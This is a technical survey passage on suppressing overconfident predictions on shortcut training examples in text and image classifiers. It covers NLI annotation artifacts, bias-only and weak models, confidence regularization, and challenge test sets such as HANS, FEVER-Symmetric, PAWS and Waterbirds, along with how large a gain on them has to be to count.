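# Suppressing overconfident predictions on shortcut training examples: methods, out-of-distribution gains and the cost in ordinary accuracy

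## Shortcuts, confidence, and the idea of suppressing it

A classifier is a model that gives each input one label from a fixed list, such as spam or not spam. Shortcut learning happens when a classifier gets its training examples right by using a surface feature that is correlated with the label in the training data but not in the task itself. Such a classifier does well on test data collected in the same way as the training data, but badly on data where the feature doesn't predict the label. One family of remedies scores each training example by how easily the label can be predicted from the feature, then either gives high-scoring examples less weight in training or trains the classifier to be less confident about them.

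As a toy example in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network correctly classified new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers moved the shapes around, because it had learned positions and ignored shape. Both rules fit the training pictures equally well, so the pictures could not show which rule the researchers intended. In-distribution accuracy is accuracy on held-out data drawn like the training data, which here means pictures with the original layout. Out-of-distribution accuracy, in the narrow sense that matters for shortcuts, is accuracy on data where the link between shortcut and label no longer holds or is reversed.

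### Two shortcuts in natural language inference

Most of the work on suppressing shortcuts uses the task of natural language inference. The model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither (labelled "neutral"). The two big training sets are SNLI, with about 550,000 pairs built on photo captions, and MultiNLI, with about 393,000 pairs from a wider range of texts. For both, crowd workers read a premise and wrote one hypothesis for each label.

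Workers who have to write hundreds of contradictions can do it quickly by negating something. Given a caption about a woman selling bamboo sticks, one worker wrote that she "is not taking money for any of her sticks". To measure how much such habits reveal about the label, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple word-counting classifier on the hypotheses alone, without the premises. It got 67% of SNLI right, where always guessing the most common label gets 34%, and about 53% of MultiNLI, where that guess gets 35%. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, found that all the SNLI hypotheses they examined containing "Nobody" were labelled contradictions, as were 84% of those containing "no".

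The other standard example is word overlap. If every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise, "entailment" is usually a good guess, but "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not entail "The doctor paid the actor". McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, counted 2,158 MultiNLI training pairs that support the overlap rule and 261 that contradict it. Of those 261, 133 have a negation in the premise and none in the hypothesis, so a model could account for them with a second shortcut and still keep the overlap rule.

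A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not in the task. The feature can still be one the model needs, such as the word "not". *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual* (He, Zha and Wang, 2019) attributes the problem to the relation between feature and label: the feature may be just as common at test time as in training, while the probability of each label given the feature changes. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) defines a shortcut more strictly, as a rule that agrees with the intended one on every training input and is shorter to write down. Language cases are less clear-cut, since "not" gives the right answer only most of the time.

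A shortcut example is a training example whose correct label can be predicted from a shortcut alone; many papers call it "biased". In a counter-shortcut example, the shortcut points to the wrong label. Counter-shortcut examples can be very scarce. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) describes a MultiNLI training split in which 1,521 of 206,175 pairs, about one in 136, combine a negation word with the label "entailment".

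### Three training pairs

Three invented pairs make the methods easier to follow. They all share the premise "A man is playing a guitar on a stage."

| Pair | Hypothesis | Correct label | Bias-only probability of the correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The man is not playing anything. | contradiction | 0.90 |
| B | The man is making music. | entailment | 0.33 |
| C | The man is not asleep. | entailment | 0.05 |

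The last column comes from a bias-only model, which is deliberately limited so that it can learn little but the shortcut. This one detects only whether the hypothesis contains a negation word. If it does, the model assigns a probability of 0.90 to contradiction and 0.05 to each of the other two labels. Otherwise, it assigns a third to each label. Pair A is a shortcut example, pair B has no cue, and pair C is a counter-shortcut example. The 0.90 is made up, but it lies between the figures Poliak and colleagues found for "no" and "Nobody".

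### Why a solved example keeps pushing

Most of the founding experiments used BERT, a language model that Google first trained on a large body of raw text. Researchers then fine-tune it, which means that they train it further on labelled examples of one task. For each pair of sentences the fine-tuned network produces three raw scores, one per label, called logits. The softmax function turns the logits $z_i$ into probabilities that add up to 1:

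$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

The usual loss is cross-entropy, $L = -\sum_i y_i \log p_i$. The target $y_i$ is 1 for the correct label and 0 for the others, so the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the correct label. Standard training, also called empirical risk minimisation, adjusts the network to lower the average loss, with every example counting equally.

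How hard does one example pull on one logit? Putting the softmax into the loss, and using the fact that the targets add up to 1, gives the answer in a line:

$$L = -\sum_i y_i z_i + \log\sum_k e^{z_k} \quad\Rightarrow\quad \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i} = p_i - y_i$$

The gradient for a logit is the predicted probability minus the target, as *Understanding and Improving Knowledge Distillation* (2020) also states. Training moves a logit in the opposite direction to its gradient, so a negative gradient raises the logit.

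Suppose 100 training pairs have a negation word in the hypothesis. Ninety are contradictions like pair A, and ten have other labels, including pair C. At the start, the network gives every label a probability of about a third, so each contradiction pushes the contradiction logit up with a strength of 0.67, and each of the other ten pushes it down with a strength of 0.33. The total push is 60 up and a little over 3 down, and the network can easily follow it by tying "not" to contradiction. This is consistent with *Towards Interpreting and Mitigating Shortcut Learning Behavior of NLU Models* (Du, Manjunatha and colleagues, 2021), in which BERT-type models picked up shortcut features very early in training, while the loss fell fast.

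A network given only the negation word would stop at a probability of 0.90, where ninety upward pushes of 0.10 balance ten downward pushes of 0.90. But BERT receives both sentences in full, so it can learn to handle the ten exceptions separately, by comparing the sentences or by memorising those ten. After that, the exceptions no longer hold pair A at 0.90. Raising its probability to 0.99 cuts its loss from 0.105 to 0.010 and leaves a gradient of −0.01, which keeps shrinking as the logit rises but never reaches zero at any finite value. If the other two logits stay at 0, the contradiction logit has to rise from 2.9 to 5.3 for a probability of 0.99 and to 7.6 for 0.999.

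The formula also does not depend on how the logit rose. A larger weight on "not" lowers the loss on pair A just as well as a better comparison of the two sentences would. McCoy and colleagues make the general point that when a crude rule often gives the right output, the loss provides little incentive to learn anything better.

### What "overconfident" means here

A model is overconfident when the probabilities it assigns to its predictions are higher than the share of those predictions that are correct. Of 100 predictions made at 0.8, about 80 should be correct; if only 65 are, the model is overconfident. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) found that the large networks of the time were overconfident. They attributed this partly to the fact that after a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, training can still reduce the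 loss by raising the network's confidence.

With shortcuts, though, whether a model is overconfident depends on the data used to test it. The network that stopped at 0.90 is right 90% of the time on data like its training set, so its confidence there matches its accuracy. It becomes overconfident only where "not" no longer goes with contradiction. In *The Reliability Paradox*, Bihani and Rayz (2024) found a similar pattern in five fine-tuned models on eight text tasks. The models whose probabilities matched their accuracy better tended to rely more on words strongly tied to a label. For BERT on news topics, such words drove 97% of predictions, and the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.01. (Their measure is loose, since it counts "awesome" in a positive review as a shortcut.) Good probabilities on ordinary test data are therefore no evidence that a model has avoided shortcuts.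 And a method that lowers confidence on shortcut examples may well push it below what in-distribution accuracy would justify.

### Soft targets and self-distillation

The push on pair A never ends because its target is exactly 1. With a soft target, a training label that gives a probability for each class, the push can end. Suppose the target for contradiction on pair A is 0.6 and the model gives 0.9. The gradient is 0.9 − 0.6 = +0.3, so training lowers the logit until the probability reaches 0.6, where the push stops.

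Soft targets often come from another model. In distillation, the technique of *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), a "student" network trains on the output probabilities of a "teacher", and the gradient has the same form, with the teacher's probability in place of $y_i$. The teacher is usually larger than the student, as *Self-Knowledge Distillation with Progressive Refinement of Targets* (2020) notes. In self-distillation the two have the same architecture, so the method doesn't produce a smaller model. It is still attractive because the teacher's targets carry information about which wrong labels are nearly right, and because a researcher can alter them before the student trains on them.

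### Score, suppress, retrain, test

Gururangan and colleagues gave two reasons not to simply delete the shortcut examples. Removing every contradiction that contains "no" would leave the word mostly in neutral and entailed hypotheses, creating a new shortcut in the opposite direction. Models also learn useful facts from easy examples, such as that a dog is an animal. When He and colleagues tried deletion, in-distribution accuracy dropped markedly.

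The milder methods all begin by giving every training example a shortcut degree, a number from 0 to 1 for how far a shortcut can solve it. The simplest choice is the bias-only model's probability on the correct label, which is 0.90, 0.33 and 0.05 for pairs A, B and C. The methods then use that number to change the loss, and they can do so through different parts of the gradient $p_i - y_i$. One option is to multiply the whole difference by a weight below 1, so that pair A contributes less to the update. Another is to soften the target $y_i$. A third is to compute $p_i$ from the bias-only model together with the main model, which is the one to be made robust and kept. The bias-only model already predicts pair A well, so the main model can gain little from learning it. The main model trains on the changed loss and is then used alone at test time, on both in-distribution and out-of-distribution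 data.

These ideas developed over about three years. The two studies of hypothesis-only classifiers date from the spring of 2018, and the term Gururangan and colleagues gave their findings, "annotation artifacts", remained in use. In 2019 He and colleagues and, independently, Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer, in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, trained main models in an ensemble with a bias-only model. Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), in *Mind the Trade-off*, connected shortcuts with overconfidence and proposed confidence regularization, which is self-distillation with the teacher's probabilities flattened in proportion to the shortcut degree. In 2021 Du and colleagues kept the flattening and devised a new score for their method, LTGR (Long-Tailed distribution Guided Regularizer). The approach is still in use. Mathew (2026), in *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural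 Language Inference*, applied a weighted loss of this kind to a 14-million-parameter classifier. Small fine-tuned classifiers are also still used alongside large language models, for instance in content moderation and in choosing which tool an AI agent should call, as Roitman (2026) describes in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*.

Utama and colleagues and Du and colleagues both reported better out-of-distribution accuracy with in-distribution accuracy intact. The main question about these methods is whether lowering confidence on examples like pair A leads to correct answers on examples like pair C without reducing accuracy on ordinary data. There is good reason to expect some reduction, because "not" is a useful hint on data like the training set, and a model that uses it less gives up some of that information. He and colleagues add that playing down the easy examples shrinks the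 effective training set. The survey *Learning Shortcuts* (Bihani and Rayz, 2024) lists lost in-distribution accuracy among the known drawbacks of such methods.

Utama and colleagues argue that a model which has really learned to compare the two sentences should still get pair A right, with or without the cue. But a model's confidence on pair A can also drop from 0.97 to 0.60 while it still answers "contradiction" because of the word "not". The model would then keep its in-distribution accuracy by relying on the cue, and only examples like pair C could reveal this.

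## Test sets on which the shortcut fails

In pair C the hypothesis contains "not" and still follows from the premise, so a model that relies on the negation word gets it wrong. Ordinary test sets contain few pairs like this, so researchers have built test sets that each contain many examples on which a particular shortcut fails. The table shows what a model would score on the main ones by following only the shortcut. Results are hard to interpret without this baseline, since a score of 55% is barely better than the shortcut on HANS but far better than the shortcut on PAWS.

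| Test set | Size | Shortcut | Score from the shortcut alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| HANS | 30,000 sentence pairs | shared words mean "entailment" | 50% |
| MNLI-hard | about 46% of a MultiNLI test set | words in the hypothesis | 0% |
| FEVER-Symmetric | 956 pairs, later 1,420 | words in the claim | 50% |
| PAWS (Quora part) | 677 question pairs | shared words mean "duplicate" | about 31% |
| Waterbirds | images in 4 groups | background | 0% in the worst group |
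| CelebA | images in 4 groups | gender | 0% in the worst group |
| CivilComments | comments in up to 16 groups | mention of an identity | 0% in the worst group |

### HANS and MNLI-hard

HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems) tests whether a model relies on word overlap between premise and hypothesis. McCoy and colleagues wrote 30 sentence templates and generated 1,000 examples from each. Ten templates cover plain overlap: "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not entail "The doctor paid the actor". In another ten, the hypothesis is a continuous part of the premise: "The doctor near the actor danced" does not entail "The actor danced". In the last ten, the hypothesis is a complete grammatical unit of the premise, usually a clause: "If the artist slept, the actor ran" does not entail "The artist slept". In half the templates of each kind, the premise does entail the hypothesis. A model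 that always predicts entailment when the words overlap therefore scores 100% on that half of HANS and 0% on the other. BERT came close to this, with near-perfect scores on the entailed half and under 10% on much of the rest.

Difficulty alone can't explain why the models' accuracy collapses on the second half. Crowd workers got 76% on a sample, with similar scores on the two halves (75% and 77%), and linguists got 97%. McCoy and colleagues also chose vocabulary that makes sense in any order, and verbs that occur at least 50 times in the MultiNLI training data in each relevant construction.

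MNLI-hard consists of real crowd-written pairs. Gururangan and colleagues ran their hypothesis-only classifier on the MultiNLI test sets and kept the items it got wrong. On the test set whose genres match the training data, it got 53.9% right, so the hard part is the remaining 46.1%. The classifier scores 0% there by construction, though a different hypothesis-only model would do a little better. The strongest full model they tried fell from 77.0% on the whole set to 64.1% on the hard part. Some of this drop may have nothing to do with shortcuts, because the classifier is also more likely to get items with doubtful labels wrong, which puts them in the hard set.

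### FEVER-Symmetric and PAWS

In FEVER, a fact-verification dataset, the model reads a claim and a Wikipedia passage and decides whether the passage supports the claim, refutes it or doesn't contain enough information. Annotators produced many of the false claims by adding a negation to a true one. Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) found in *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models* that 83% of the training claims containing "did not" are labelled "refutes", and that a BERT model that saw only the claims got 61.7% right, compared with a third for random guessing.

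To remove the clue, they took a claim with its evidence and wrote a second pair with the same label and contrary facts. Crossing the two pairs gives a group of four:

| | Claim: Tim Roth is an English actor | Claim: Tim Roth is an American actor |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence describes an English actor | supports | refutes |
| Evidence describes an American actor | refutes | supports |

Each claim appears once with each label, so a model that reads only the claim gets exactly half right. The first version of the test set has 956 pairs, built from 239 FEVER pairs. Standard BERT scored 86.2% on ordinary FEVER pairs with the same two labels and 58.3% on the new pairs.

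The balance depends on keeping all four pairs together. Schuster and colleagues list their scores under "generated" pairs. If that excludes the original pair from each group, the original claim appears only with its label reversed. A claim-only rule that was right on the original pair then gets one of the remaining three right, so the claim-only baseline would be nearer 33% than 50%.

*PAWS* (Zhang, Baldridge and He, 2019) tests paraphrase recognition. Of the roughly 400,000 question pairs in Quora Question Pairs, about 1,000 consist of two questions with the same words, and 80% of those are duplicates. The counterexamples in PAWS come from a program that swaps words of the same type and uses a language model to discard clumsy results. For example, "Can a bad person become good?" becomes "Can a good person become bad?" Five people judged each pair, and the experiments used only pairs on which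 at least four agreed.

Of the remaining Quora pairs, 31.3% are duplicates, so a model that treats shared words as proof of duplication would score roughly that. BERT got 90.5% on ordinary Quora questions and 33.5% on PAWS. A model that always answered "not duplicate" would get about 69% on PAWS. Overall accuracy could therefore double without the model learning anything about word order, so the score is meaningful only when split by label, as Utama and colleagues report it.

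### Worst-group accuracy

Group benchmarks keep ordinary-looking test data and change the scoring. Each combination of a label and a shortcut value forms a group, and the score is the accuracy on the group where the model does worst:

$$\text{worst-group accuracy} = \min_g \text{accuracy}(g)$$

In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019) trained models to do well on this measure, using one language inference task and two image tasks. One of the image tasks, Waterbirds, combines photographs of birds with land or water backgrounds. Only 56 of its 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land, and 184 show a landbird on water, according to *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026).

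Here is an invented result for 1,000 test images in roughly those proportions:

| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird | 720 of 730 correct (99%) | 28 of 40 correct (70%) |
| Waterbird | 4 of 10 correct (40%) | 215 of 220 correct (98%) |

The model gets 967 images right, an average accuracy of 96.7%, but its worst-group accuracy is 40%. A model that used only the background would give every bird on land the same label, so it would score 0% on either the landbirds or the waterbirds there. The same argument applies to any shortcut and in either direction, so the last three rows of the first table all have the same floor.

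The measure is less stable when its smallest group contains few examples. In this example, classifying one more waterbird on land correctly would raise the result by 10 points but the average by only 0.1.

CelebA has about 200,000 photographs of celebrities. The label is whether the person has blond hair, and the shortcut is gender. The training set contains 22,880 blond women and 1,387 blond men, but the people who aren't blond are split almost evenly between 71,629 women and 66,874 men. Most women aren't blond either, so the best guess from gender alone is "not blond" for everyone. That guess is right for 85% of the training images and wrong for every blond person. Poor worst-group accuracy on CelebA can therefore come from the rarity of the blond label as well as from the gender shortcut.

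The task in CivilComments is to decide whether an online comment is toxic. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) released the commonly used version in *WILDS*. Its shortcuts are mentions of eight identities, which *Let Samples Speak* (2025) lists as male, female, LGBTQ, Christian, Muslim, other religions, Black and White. Combining each identity with each of the two labels gives 16 groups, which Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) use in *UNMASK*. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) also describes a version with four groups. The smallest group has 1,003 comments in the 16-group version and 12,731 in the four-group version, so results are comparable only between papers that use the same groups.

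### How large a gain has to be

The current version of FEVER-Symmetric has 708 pairs for development and 712 for testing. If a model's true accuracy is 57% and the test pairs are a random sample, the standard error of its score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.57 \times 0.43}{712}} \approx 0.019$$

or 1.9 percentage points. A 95% interval runs from about 53% to 61%. This is a rough figure, because pairs that share sentences aren't independent. If the model tended to get whole groups of four right or wrong together, the error could be as high as 3.7 points.

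The standard error of the difference in accuracy between two models would be 2.6 points if each were tested on its own random sample of 712 pairs. Both models are tested on the same pairs, which lowers the standard error. If one model is right and the other wrong on 15% of the pairs (a guess), it is about 1.5 points.

*End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora* (2019) reports gains of 9.8 and 7.5 points on FEVER-Symmetric for its two methods, too large for sampling error to explain. Schuster and colleagues' code release reports a gain of 4.2 points, from 57.5% to 61.6%, averaged over five training runs, which is probably real. The two variants in *Learning from others' mistakes* (2020) gained 4.8 and 2.7 points, and the smaller gain could easily be luck. Standard BERT scored 55.1% in that paper and 57.5% in the code release, a difference almost as large as the 2.7-point gain,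 though the two may not have used the same version of the test.

HANS has 30,000 items, so by the same formula its sampling error is only 0.3 points, but its scores vary widely between training runs. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT on MultiNLI 100 times, changing only the initial weights of the final classifier and the order of the training examples. On ordinary MultiNLI data, all the runs scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. On the HANS items where plain word overlap is misleading, they ranged from 5% to 55%, with a mean of 28% and a standard deviation of 12 points. On the simplest of these items, where subject and object swap places, they ranged from 0% to 66%.

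Those items make up a sixth of HANS, so they alone can change the overall score by more than 8 points between the unluckiest and the luckiest run. That is as large as the gain Utama and colleagues report on HANS for confidence regularization. Their figures are averages with a spread of just over a point, so the choice of seed is unlikely to explain the gain, but an 8-point gain from a single run would be very weak evidence. Baseline scores also differ between studies. The category averages of the 100 runs give 56.7% overall, whereas Utama and colleagues report 61.1% for standard BERT.

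These runs seem to have reached different solutions, not noisy versions of the same one. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes follow-up work in which the runs that handled word order and the runs that relied on overlap fell into separate basins, or regions of the space of possible weights where the loss is low. Standard training can reach either basin, and the in-distribution score barely differs between them.

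On a small test set, by contrast, runs of equal quality can score differently because they happen to get different items right. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) separates this effect from real differences in quality between runs, using BERT-base fine-tuned 1,000 times on a paraphrase task. The standard deviation of scores across runs was 0.80 points on the test set, but only an estimated 0.21 points on the underlying distribution. More test items would remove most of that spread, but they would not help with HANS, where the remedy is more training runs.

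### Tuning on the test set, and reversing the shortcut

Most methods that suppress shortcuts have at least one setting to choose, such as how strongly to suppress. Utama and colleagues point out that most out-of-distribution test sets come without a development set for choosing it. A researcher who tries several settings and reports the best test score is partly reporting luck. Across five runs of standard training by Schuster and colleagues, scores on FEVER-Symmetric had a standard deviation of 1.6 points. If scores are normally distributed, the best of ten such runs of the same method would beat the average by about 2.5 points.

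A separate development set removes that luck, but not the advantage of knowing how the test data will differ. Schuster and colleagues split their data so that others could tune on the 708 development pairs, where the claim words are as useless as in the test set. *ProoFVer* (2021) went further and trained its fact-verification system on those pairs before evaluating it on the other 712. Group benchmarks usually allow the same advantage. In *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024) select models by worst-group accuracy on validation data, which requires shortcut labels for that data. Luck can also return when a validation group is small. In the Waterbirds split of *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, the validation set has 13 waterbirds on land, so a single image changes that group's accuracy by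 nearly 8 points.

A method can also score well on such a test by learning the shortcut and reversing it. VQA-CP, which tests how well models answer questions about images, re-sorts an existing dataset so that the usual answers to questions with a given opening differ between training and test data. Suppose "yes" is the right answer to 80% of the questions that begin "Is there a" in training, but only 20% in the test. A model that learned to favor "yes" and then answered "no" every time would get 80% of those test questions right without looking at the image. *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (2020) argues that almost all published methods evaluated on VQA-CP had been designed for its particular test set. It calls this a case of Goodhart's law, by which a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure.

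Reversing the shortcut can raise scores on some of the tests in the first table but not others. On HANS, the rule "shared words mean no entailment" still scores only 50%, as does a reversed claim rule on complete groups of FEVER-Symmetric. Worst-group accuracy stays at 0%. On PAWS, however, the reversed rule scores about 69%. MNLI-hard is also vulnerable because filtering out the easy items can reverse the "no" shortcut, as Gururangan and colleagues warned. A gain on PAWS or MNLI-hard therefore needs support from a balanced test.

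Even a real gain may not come from the mechanism its inventors intended. Several methods for VQA-CP used human attention maps to direct the model to the relevant part of the image. Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, replaced those maps with random, irrelevant cues and got similar improvements. They argue that the extra training term acted as a general restraint on overfitting to the questions. A simple penalty that needed no maps came close to the best results of the time.

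*Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA* (Reich and Schultz, 2024) partly defends visual grounding methods. The image features in such experiments often lack the object the question is about, so the cues had little to point to. The methods helped much more when the features included that object. Both findings can be true, and the random-cue experiment remains a good control. For a method that scores training examples by shortcut degree, the equivalent control is to shuffle the scores among the examples and see whether the gain disappears.

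### Re-examinations, and the tests still in use

Bell and colleagues compared eight group benchmarks using 22 training methods, and found that they often disagree. The best method on Waterbirds was the second-worst on NICO++, another image benchmark. To find out which benchmarks measure shortcut reliance at all, they compared a standard model with one trained on reweighted data, in which small groups count for more:

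$$K = \log \frac{P(\text{correct labels of the worst group} \mid \text{reweighted model})}{P(\text{correct labels of the worst group} \mid \text{standard model})}$$

A high $K$ means that countering the shortcut makes the worst group much easier to predict. $K$ was 2.39 for CelebA, 1.32 for Waterbirds and 1.00 for CivilComments. For MultiNLI, with groups defined by negation words, it was −0.15, so the reweighted model did slightly worse on the worst group than the standard one. Bell and colleagues also expected benchmarks with similar $K$ to rank methods similarly. MultiNLI failed this check, so they concluded that it isn't a valid benchmark for this purpose.

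That verdict is weaker than it looks, because Bell and colleagues compared MultiNLI with the image benchmarks even though they computed $K$ with BERT for text and with an image network for pictures, and note that the two kinds of value aren't comparable. The verdict also covers only the negation groups, not HANS or MNLI-hard. The disagreement between benchmarks is better supported, and is a good reason to distrust a method that has done best on only one of them. Bell and colleagues also object to CelebA because its binary gender label, assigned by outside annotators, reinforces harmful views, and they think nobody should use it for benchmarking.

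The test sets in use have hardly changed. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* still lists MultiNLI as an established benchmark, and *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) calls Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments widely used. Ravuru and Srivastava, for example, still use HANS in their experiments.

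*Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) makes a newer complaint, that the standard benchmarks cover few tasks and few shortcuts, and that researchers know the groups in advance. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Let Samples Sing in Chorus*, add that the annotated shortcut may not be the one the model uses, since this can vary with the architecture and even with the random starting weights. Of ten candidate cues on MultiNLI, Ravuru and Srivastava confirmed that BERT relied on nine and RoBERTa, a closely related model, on six. A test built around a cue that a model never used can't show whether a method has made that model more robust.

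## Scoring how easily a shortcut solves each training example

Every method that suppresses shortcut examples needs a score for each training example before it can change the loss. If researchers know the shortcut, they can train a model on that feature alone and see which examples it solves. Otherwise they must rely on indirect signs, such as how early in training a model gets an example right. Those signs are less reliable, because some examples are easy even without the shortcut and others look hard only because they are mislabeled.

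### When the shortcut is known

For a known shortcut, the score is the bias-only model's probability $p_b$ for the correct label $y$, given only the shortcut features $b(x)$ of an example $x$:

$$s(x) = p_b(y \mid b(x))$$

For the hypothesis-only shortcut, $b(x)$ is the example without its premise. For word overlap, it can be a few hand-made features, such as the share of hypothesis words that also occur in the premise. The bias-only model can be large. *Don't Discard All the Biased Instances* (Amirkhani and Pilehvar, 2021) used a full-sized BERT as its hypothesis-only model, limited only by not receiving the premise.

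An example without the cue still scores above 0. Pair B, for instance, has no negation but scores 0.33. A method that treats the score as the amount of shortcut in an example will therefore suppress Pair B slightly, even though the negation shortcut doesn't apply to it.

Someone also has to identify the shortcut first. Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020) object in *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases* that this takes a separate, laborious analysis of every new dataset, and that some shortcuts are complex patterns of style and syntax.

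### Models learn shortcuts early

Most scores for unknown shortcuts are based on the assumption that a model learns shortcuts before it learns the task. Utama and colleagues tested this with an artificial shortcut, a digit added to the hypothesis in 30% of the MultiNLI training examples. The digit matched the correct label in most of these examples (0 for contradiction, 1 for entailment, 2 for neutral) but not in the rest. They fine-tuned BERT on the whole training set and, during training, tested it on two versions of the test data, one with only matching digits and one with only misleading digits.

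Early in training, accuracy reached 100% on the test version with matching digits and fell to almost 0% on the version with misleading ones. The two versions differ only in the digit, so the model was relying on the digit rather than the sentences. This happened at every setting from 60% to 90% matching digits, most clearly at the higher percentages.

The experiment is good evidence that BERT learns a very easy shortcut early, but a digit that encodes the label is a much cleaner cue than any that crowd workers introduce. For a score based on early learning to work, it must also be true that what a model learns early is mostly shortcuts, which is harder to establish.

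### Deliberately weak models

Utama and colleagues turned the observation into a score by training a second copy of the main model on very little data. They used three passes over 2,000 random examples for MultiNLI and four passes over 500 examples for Quora question pairs, an easier task. This "shallow" model predicts labels for the remaining training examples, and the probability it assigns to an example's correct label is that example's shortcut degree.

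The repeated passes matter because a model that had seen 5,000 examples only once gave most of its chosen labels a probability of about 0.4, barely above chance, so its scores hardly separated one example from another. Utama and colleagues looked for a deliberately overconfident model, one that was right on 60% to 70% of unseen training examples but gave more than 90% of its predictions a probability above 0.9. Such a model's scores cluster near 1 where it is right and near 0 where it is confidently wrong.

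The shallow model might learn different things from a different sample of 2,000 examples. To check this, Utama and colleagues trained ten shallow models with different samples and starting weights, then split the MultiNLI development set by whether each of two hand-made shortcut models could solve the example. The shallow models got 79–85% right on examples that the overlap model solved and 56–59% on the others. For the hypothesis-only model, the figures were 72–77% and 48–50%. The shallow models therefore pick up both shortcuts fairly consistently, although the researchers also saw one fail to learn anything, which is easy to notice. But the shallow models are still right about half the time where the hypothesis-only model fails, compared with a third for guessing. Some of those correct answers may come from word overlap, and some from actually comparing the sentences.

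*Learning from others' mistakes* limits the size of the model instead of the data. Its bias-only model is TinyBERT, which has 4 million parameters to BERT's 110 million and trains on the full training set. TinyBERT reaches 67% accuracy on MultiNLI. On HANS it follows the overlap rule almost perfectly, with 99.8% accuracy on the entailed half and 0.4% on the other. To find out which cues TinyBERT had learned, the researchers sorted 1,000 training examples on which it was confident and wrong. It had predicted contradiction in 46% of them, nearly always with a negation in the hypothesis, and entailment in 51%, mostly with at least five words shared between the sentences. The two best-known MultiNLI shortcuts could account for 86% of the errors. These examples are counter-shortcut examples like pair C, and the researchers found them without specifying any shortcuts to TinyBERT in advance.

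The weak model must not be too good, however. The same paper tried weak models of up to 41 million parameters, training the main model in a product of experts with each. With the largest, the main model got 97% on the half of HANS where overlap is misleading, but 3% on the other half and 28% on ordinary MultiNLI. It had roughly learned to reverse the overlap rule. A capable weak model gets most examples right, whether or not a shortcut solves them, which leaves the main model to learn from the few unusual examples that remain.

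*A Too-Good-to-be-True Prior to Reduce Shortcut Reliance* (Dagaev, Roads and colleagues, 2021) argues that a hard problem is unlikely to have a trivial solution, so whatever a trivial network can learn is probably a shortcut. Its scorer for images has a single convolutional layer with four channels, followed by a classification layer. Dagaev and colleagues tested it on pairs of classes from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, after adding a shortcut to 30% of the images. The shortcut was either a three-pixel line in the corner, red for one class and blue for the other, or a faint noise pattern.

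The small network's scores alone separated marked images from unmarked ones with 91.5% accuracy for the line and 90.4% for the noise. Scores from a full-sized network had 70.0% accuracy in both cases, which is no better than calling every image unmarked, since 70% of them are.

Dagaev and colleagues also use a weak model to check a whole dataset. If it is nearly as accurate as a large model, that is a reason to look for a shortcut. On a version of the MNIST handwritten digits in which color reveals the digit, a one-layer model's accuracy came within 2.9 points of a deep network's. The deep network got 99.9% on such data, but only 38.4% on digits without the color cue.

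Scores from weak models seem to work about as well as hand-made ones. Utama and colleagues used the shallow model's scores in three different losses and got 67.7–68.6% on HANS, against 61.5% for standard training. They quote 67.9–69.2% from earlier papers that used the same three losses with scores for the known overlap shortcut. The comparison is rough because the results come from separate experiments.

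### LTGR's score: word statistics and explanations

Du and colleagues do without a bias-only model. Their method, LTGR, checks whether the words a trained model relies on are also the words most strongly tied to a label in the training data. It measures the tie between a word $w$ and a label $y$ by their local mutual information:

$$\text{LMI}(w, y) = p(w, y)\,\log\frac{p(y \mid w)}{p(y)}$$

Here $p(w, y)$ measures how often the word occurs with the label, and the logarithm measures how much the word raises the label's probability. The table applies the formula to invented counts for a million words of text, assuming each label applies to a third of the examples.

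| Word | Occurrences | Share that occur with "contradiction" | LMI with "contradiction" |
|---|---|---|---|
| not | 10,000 | 90% | 0.0089 |
| the | 60,000 | 34% | 0.0004 |
| nobody | 100 | 98% | 0.0001 |

"Nobody" is the best clue to the label, but it ranks last because it is rare. "The" ranks higher, though it is almost useless for predicting the label. Du and colleagues rank all words this way for each label and call the top 5% the head of the distribution. As the formula would suggest, the head contains many stop words, punctuation marks and numbers, along with the negations.

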